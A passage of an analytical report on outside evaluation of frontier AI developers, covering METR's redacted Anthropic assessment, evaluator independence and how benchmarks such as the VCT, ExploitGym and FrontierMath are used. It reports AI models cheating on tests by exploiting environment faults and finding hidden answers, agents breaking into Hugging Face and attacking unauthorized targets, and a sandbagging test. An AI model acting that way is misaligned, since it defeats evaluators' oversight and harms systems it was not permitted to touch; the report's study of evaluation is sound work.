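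Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. His argument is credible, because a list of bottlenecks and an estimate of how much each improvement had achieved would help a competitor decide what to work on, and faster competitors would add to the risk that METR was studying. But almost any good evidence about why research is speeding up would also help someone speed it up, so the exception for sensitive information can cover most of a report on this subject.

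Anthropic has also refused to show the evidence to legislators. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

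The argument about competitors is weaker when the reader is a parliamentary committee. Its members do not build AI models, so the danger is that the material might leak, which Anthropic could make less likely by letting a few of them read it under supervision. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions to get a report at all, but he also supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

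A developer can also limit what the public learns by limiting what the evaluator examines. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers know that the question is open. If METR had not been free to disclose it, readers would have had no reason to ask, because a dropped check leaves no visible redaction.

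### Payment, staff and political attacks

Readers who cannot check the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR is fairly independent financially. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Free model use is a smaller conflict than a fee, because METR cannot pay salaries with it. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could financially afford to lose any one developer's goodwill.

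Other evaluators have closer financial ties to the companies they test, including those that accept OpenAI's offer of payment. The managers responsible for Accenture's billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic have a reason to keep it going, even though a consultancy that large may not need Anthropic to survive.

Operational independence is harder for any evaluator to achieve. An evaluator who works on a developer's laptop, with the developer's data and tools, cannot continue if the developer switches off her account. METR's financial reserves don't help, because only Anthropic can grant access to its unreleased models and training records.

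Staff also move between evaluators and developers. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Its general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. A reviewer would more easily catch a biased calculation than notice that the team member had avoided a question.

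Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. Developers and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small field, and that people from frontier companies are well qualified to evaluate the models.

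People who have trained large models know where problems tend to occur, so a centre that refused to hire them would have less skill. But readers cannot tell whether an evaluator was too generous to former colleagues unless they can see the evidence. A waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at companies they have assessed would remove one incentive to be generous without reducing the number of experts available to do the work.

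By September 2026, these ties had become a political issue. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety and benchmarking groups were too close to the leading companies, and critics singled out METR and others for their links to effective altruism. An evaluator too friendly with a developer would probably play down risks, while one committed to a movement that has long warned about AI might exaggerate them. An evaluator could have both biases, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

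That month, Elon Musk proposed an alternative in which American and Chinese developers would review each other's models. They would have the expertise and would be unlikely to be lenient. But Anthropic seems unlikely to show a direct competitor the material it has withheld from a parliamentary committee.

Gyges's argument that METR is too weak to act as a check on Anthropic concerns power as well as bias. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its recent work is much closer to an audit than its early tests were, but a developer that presents a METR assessment as proof of outside oversight may be claiming more than METR itself has claimed.

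### Fear of losing access

In its November assessment, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This matters even if no developer makes a threat, because an evaluator who has spent years building trust with four developers knows that any of them can decline the next project without giving a reason.

METR's experience with Anthropic is mildly reassuring, because blunt criticism evidently did not end the relationship. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more information on the same subject. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had unusual reasons to welcome scrutiny as it prepared to sell shares. Readers also cannot see any criticism that METR decided to leave out.

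Several evaluators at each company would make it harder for a developer to punish one of them quietly, and would give readers more than one opinion. How much this helps depends on how different the evaluators are. Suppose that each of three has a 20% chance of missing or playing down a serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three do so is

0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1%. If they share donors, methods and the same fear of losing access, they will often make the same mistake, and in the worst case the chance stays at 20%. Adding an academic group with different funding might therefore achieve more than adding another organisation that closely resembles METR.

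Pooled funding would address the payment problem more directly. Developers could contribute to a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could choose and pay the evaluators. No developer could then reward a friendly evaluator or cut the fee of a critical one. But each developer would still control the laptops, the records and the redactions, so the fund would do little to reduce the dependence that worries METR.

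### Publishing the evidence

In September, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing evidence about loss of control. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they should be able to use the published report to reach their own view on difficult scientific questions, even if they disagree with the evaluator.

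She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to copy them, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, because a report that shows its evidence and methods makes it easier to tell a thorough investigator from an overly friendly one.

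The third benefit matters to the disputes about METR's independence. Critics who distrust an evaluator's donors or spouse can look for errors in her work if her data and reasoning are public, but if these are secret, they tend to argue about who she is. Cotra offers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as a reasonable, though imperfect, example of openness. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

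The assessment of Anthropic's research was much further from this ideal. Cotra had not worked on it or seen the unredacted version, so when she wrote about it the next day, she too had to take most of the reasoning on trust. Her argument also applies less easily to evidence about the pace of research. If Anthropic publishes exactly how its monitors fail, other developers can fix similar faults in their own, whereas publishing exactly how AI speeds up its research can help them speed up theirs. Openness about the pace of research therefore has a greater downside than openness about safeguards, and developers have a better case for redacting that evidence.

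Even redactions about the pace of research need not be permanent. Knowledge of a bottleneck or an algorithmic trick usually loses commercial value as competitors discover it, so Anthropic could agree to release parts of the omitted evidence after a fixed period. White's letter gave no date for this. In the meantime, a second evaluator could read the redacted material and state publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. That would reveal no more to competitors than METR's summary did, and readers would no longer have to depend on one organisation's judgement.

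## Which benchmarks developers accept and act on

A developer can let an evaluator publish a result and then ignore it. Early access may make the evaluator's work harder to ignore. If an evaluator runs its own benchmark on an unreleased model and the developer includes the score in the system card, the next model may be tested on the same benchmark so that readers can compare the two. After a few releases, the benchmark could become a standard. If this happens, a developer that chooses its evaluators also influences which risks people measure, and universities have less influence because they rarely test models before release.

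### Outside benchmarks in recent system cards

The account explains only some of the outside benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, examined the model before its September release, and the card includes their results. But OpenAI also adopted four public cyber benchmarks and ran them itself, so their makers needed no access to the model.

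Anthropic also uses benchmarks from a mix of sources. In July 2026, it added two to its cyber tests for Claude Opus 5. CyScenarioBench comes from Irregular, which often tests unreleased models, and ExploitGym is an academic benchmark.

Google's practice is harder to follow. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but each reported it differently. Google also does more of the work itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. An evaluator could therefore have early access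 to a Gemini model without the public ever learning about the evaluator's benchmark.

| Benchmark | Maker | Who ran it on GPT-6 Astra | Other models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | SecureBio and OpenAI | o3, GPT-5.5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 |
| Attacks from the IPI Arena | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol |
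| ExploitGym | Academic researchers | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 |
| ExploitBench | Other outside makers | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Other outside makers | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ProtocolQA, in an adapted form | FutureHouse, a research nonprofit | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |

ExploitGym is the clearest counterexample to the account, because this academic benchmark has shaped both the cyber and the alignment sections of the card. In each of its 869 challenges, the model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's agents were attempting some of the hardest challenges when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since turned the benchmark into an alignment test by adding a second target that the model has no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra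 never did.

Developers also still use older university benchmarks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with Claude and Gemini models on GPQA Diamond, part of a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers led from New York University published in 2023. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 93.7%. Developers adopted this benchmark because anyone could run it, but with scores this close to the maximum, it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

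Academics can also contribute data. For one of its new biology tests, OpenAI used an academic collaborator's unpublished measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying versions of a receptor from 35 mammals. The model had to predict these results, which could not have been in its training data. The collaborator could supply the measurements without access to the model.

Benchmarks that a developer can run automatically are easy to adopt, but their makers have little control over them afterwards. OpenAI changed the grading of SEC-bench Pro because the public version could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited. It also turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and retired the public benchmark CVE-Bench because models had become too good at it. OpenAI made these decisions itself, though each may have been sensible. SecureBio, by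 contrast, could report several of its own tests together, including one on which GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor (61.6% against 67.6%).

Early access therefore seems to matter less for getting a benchmark into a system card than for deciding how to run it and what to report alongside it. Even for SecureBio and Irregular, it is unclear whether developers use their benchmarks because the two organisations have access, or gave them access because their benchmarks were good.

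### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT shows how an outside benchmark can affect a developer's decisions. OpenAI uses 322 of its questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so blind guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

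OpenAI uses SecureBio's expert scores to decide what precautions a model needs. SecureBio tested 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI took 31% as roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile and made this an "indicative threshold" for High biological capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold on this test and on two of the three others that OpenAI uses for the same purpose, so OpenAI kept its High safeguards.

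The influence is limited, though. GPT-6 Astra already scores so far above 31% that a few points more or less would change nothing. The next threshold, Critical, concerns helping experts design new threats, and OpenAI measures that with other tests.

SecureBio and OpenAI also scored the model slightly differently. OpenAI's run gave 55.78%, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, which OpenAI uses as a cautious upper limit. The difference implies that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out altogether. Applying its method to OpenAI's run would give

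55.78 / (100 − 7.33) ≈ 60.2%.

SecureBio's own figure, from a pre-release checkpoint, was 57.8%. All these numbers support the same conclusion about the threshold, but a reader comparing 63.11% for one model with 57.8% for another could mistake a change of scoring rule for progress.

Leaving out refusals makes scores hard to compare when a model refuses many questions. Reporting on tests of another pre-release checkpoint, SecureBio notes that only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had higher corrected scores than the checkpoint on two of its other benchmarks, and that these models refused 35% to 90% of the questions. A model that refuses 90% of the questions is graded only on the other 10%, which may well be easier or more innocent. A helpful-only version would give a fairer comparison, but normally only a developer can provide one.

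The test has stayed in use for well over a year. OpenAI included virology troubleshooting in its system card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, alongside separate biological evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI. SecureBio has since built a second version, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7%, and added tests of whether agents can carry out biological research tasks. Early access lets SecureBio run these tests on the newest models and see which tests still leave room for higher scores.

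### METR's time horizon

METR has had early access for longer than SecureBio, but its best-known measure has become less useful to developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. It labels 12 as partnerships with developers and three, all on Chinese models, as done without company involvement. None of the 15 covers a Google model. The list omits some of METR's work, but it suggests that access influences which models an evaluator studies.

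In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The uncertainty grew as models solved more of the hardest tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the range was 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein, the lead author of GPQA, calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. The model had exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tried with the same harness. In one task, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

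| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR, an independent evaluator with its own well-known benchmark, did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but had to base this largely on other benchmark scores that the developer, OpenAI, had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

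Longer tasks would help, but changing the tasks also changes the estimates for models already tested. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time of the horizon for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had to retest old models to keep the comparison fair, so a developer can also damage a benchmark by withdrawing an old model.

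METR lists no report on GPT-6 Astra. To assess whether the model could speed up AI research, OpenAI's system card uses five tests that the company ran itself. One of them uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, so an outsider could hardly have built it without working inside the company. Early access to models didn't keep METR's time-horizon tests from becoming too easy, and developers have material for building harder tests, which outside evaluators lack.

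### Secret questions and secret models

Testing a model before release usually requires the benchmark maker to risk her questions ending up in training data, the developer to risk the model leaking, or both.

A benchmark's maker usually has to trust the developer with the questions, unless the two can use a secure enclave. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", a promise not to keep what they send.

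Another approach is to write new questions faster than models can learn them. OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was partly due to memory, since the benchmark uses known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one task, the model failed to exploit its assigned flaw and instead used one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI built a similar test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the fall may be due to harder flaws, or to stricter scoring, since the original test gives credit for partial progress. The new test still left far more room to distinguish the models.

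Fresh questions work well for software flaws, because people discover new ones every week, but specialists can take days to write and check a virology question. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because fewer people can examine the questions. FrontierMath has had both problems.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but the contract prevented Epoch from saying so without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying.

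Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI in early 2025, after a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to it. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

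OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, and nobody has shown that it did. A developer could still gain an advantage without training on the exact questions, for instance by collecting practice problems of the same type. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

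A set of 50 problems can expose crude memorisation but not a small advantage. Take a model that would score about 50% on either part of the benchmark. The standard error of the difference between its score on 250 visible problems and its score on 50 withheld ones is

√(0.25/250 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.077,

or nearly 8 points. The visible score would have to be about 15 points higher before anyone could confidently rule out chance. A developer could gain 5 points from seeing the questions, and this check would probably miss it.

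Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to publish the same information from the start. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. However, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. This is a serious weakness in a respected benchmark, since correct answers to faulty problems may have been marked wrong. Very few people can check problems this difficult, and keeping the problems secret had reduced their number further.

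Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems, two of them public. GPT-6 Astra now scores 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% (36 problems) and Claude Opus 5 scores 73.2% (30 problems). Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's access to the problems, so that access cannot explain most of the progress on the benchmark. It might explain some of the four-problem gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but so might chance or a better model. Separate scores for the problems OpenAI can and cannot see would be more informative than the total.

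### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also gain an advantage by taking a test many times and publishing only its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, which began at Berkeley and ranks models by visitors' votes. The study examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

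The Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

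Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models competed on the Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than closed models. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the analysis, but the effect of choosing the best score follows from simple statistics.

Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points. A test of about 1,100 questions, on which the model gets half right, is roughly that precise. Some versions will score too high by luck and others too low. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten will on average exceed the true score by 1.54 standard errors:

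1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points.

With ten versions, the company gains 2.3 points on average without improving anything. A rival that submits a single model of the same quality has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten. With 27 versions, the average gain rises to about 3 points.

Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. The company can find out how much by testing the winner again, because luck in the first round won't carry over to the second. It can then publish only the new score. Singh and colleagues proposed instead that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. They also noted that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use.

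System cards can involve a milder kind of selection. For its GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI reported each model's maximum score at any level of effort. More effort usually does improve performance, but if two settings are equally good, choosing the higher score still adds some luck. OpenAI did at least disclose the rule. An evaluator with early access avoids this problem if she tests one agreed checkpoint and publishes her result whatever it is, provided the developer doesn't show her ten checkpoints and later choose which report to mention.

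### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluations

In May 2026, OpenAI set out what it thinks a trustworthy outside evaluation should contain. Evaluators should first specify the claim they are testing, because each kind of claim needs a different set-up. To find a model's best performance, they should use the strongest realistic harness and a generous budget. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test how well safeguards resist attack, they should attack as hard as the relevant kind of criminal would.

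The researcher should also check for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, faulty questions and sandbagging. The report should describe the harness, tools, number of attempts, tokens and cost, and explain how any problems affected the score.

Most of this is good scientific practice, and a university can do it as well as anyone. METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it matters, because readers could see how much the result depended on a decision about cheating. But some of the advice is much easier for OpenAI's partners to follow.

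Cost is one reason. The largest budget in AISI's test of a simulated network attack was 100 million tokens. At the launch price of GPT-6 Astra, an attempt that used 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost

90 × $10 + 10 × $50 = $1,400,

before any discount for repeated input. A hundred attempts would cost $140,000, while OpenAI's grants to researchers are worth at most $1,000 in credit. METR gets its tokens free.

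Access to a model's reasoning also helps evaluators interpret its test results. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control condition. An academic who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to be cautious about the result. OpenAI has provided METR and Apollo with reasoning traces since GPT-5.

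Even partners don't always get the access they need for a comparison. Apollo compared GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5, rather than the more recent predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. METR had that access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This is reasonable for OpenAI's models, since many customers use them that way and Codex's command-line version is open source. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a fixed harness for comparing different companies' coding agents, which could put competitors at a disadvantage if their models work better with other tools. OpenAI's guidance cites a case in which switching to Anthropic's Claude Code changed the scores on an academic benchmark, so a fair comparison would probably need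 more than one harness.

OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks. This favours benchmark makers who can pay specialists and keep the tasks secret over academics, who normally publish a benchmark so that others can use it. But OpenAI doesn't insist on private tasks, and the GPT-6 Astra card includes four public cyber benchmarks.

### Whether companies respond to findings

A benchmark in a system card may have no effect on what the company does. In November 2026, a Belfer Center study led by Stephen Casper examined how companies respond to outside findings in general. Casper and his colleagues started with 1,120 findings and narrowed them down in two steps.

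The researchers first selected 211 unfavourable findings about identifiable models or developers that might involve a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response that the developer had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. A new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access could count.

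| Group | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Drawn from 449 reports |
| Unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | Some documented use in policy for 40, only one of them involving binding action |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | No qualifying company response for 154, or 86% |

It would be wrong to conclude that companies ignored 86% of the serious problems. A developer might repair a fault without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or include the repair in a larger update without naming the evaluator. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be

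(25 + 77) / 179 ≈ 57%.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether that is roughly accurate. An evaluator who can't tell whether a company fixed a fault doesn't know whether to test for it again, and customers may keep relying on a safeguard she has already broken. The study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs, modelled on oversight in fields such as medicine and transport.

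During the review of gpt-oss, comments from outside assessors led OpenAI to change its worst-case fine-tuning test, which was meant to show whether a malicious user could bring the model up to High capability. OpenAI shared its method and records of the test runs with the assessors, who looked for gaps that could affect the decision to release the model.

OpenAI had good reasons to act on the assessors' advice. It had asked for the advice, received it before the release, and could not recall the weights if it had underestimated the danger. Improving a test is also usually cheaper than delaying a product or removing a feature. A critic who reports an unwelcome fault in a model that already has millions of users will find it much harder to get the developer to act.

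OpenAI also published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards differ in how they describe outsiders' involvement, and most readers cannot tell what the developer did with the advice. A similar list in every card would take little work and would let readers distinguish advice a company had considered and rejected from advice it had ignored.
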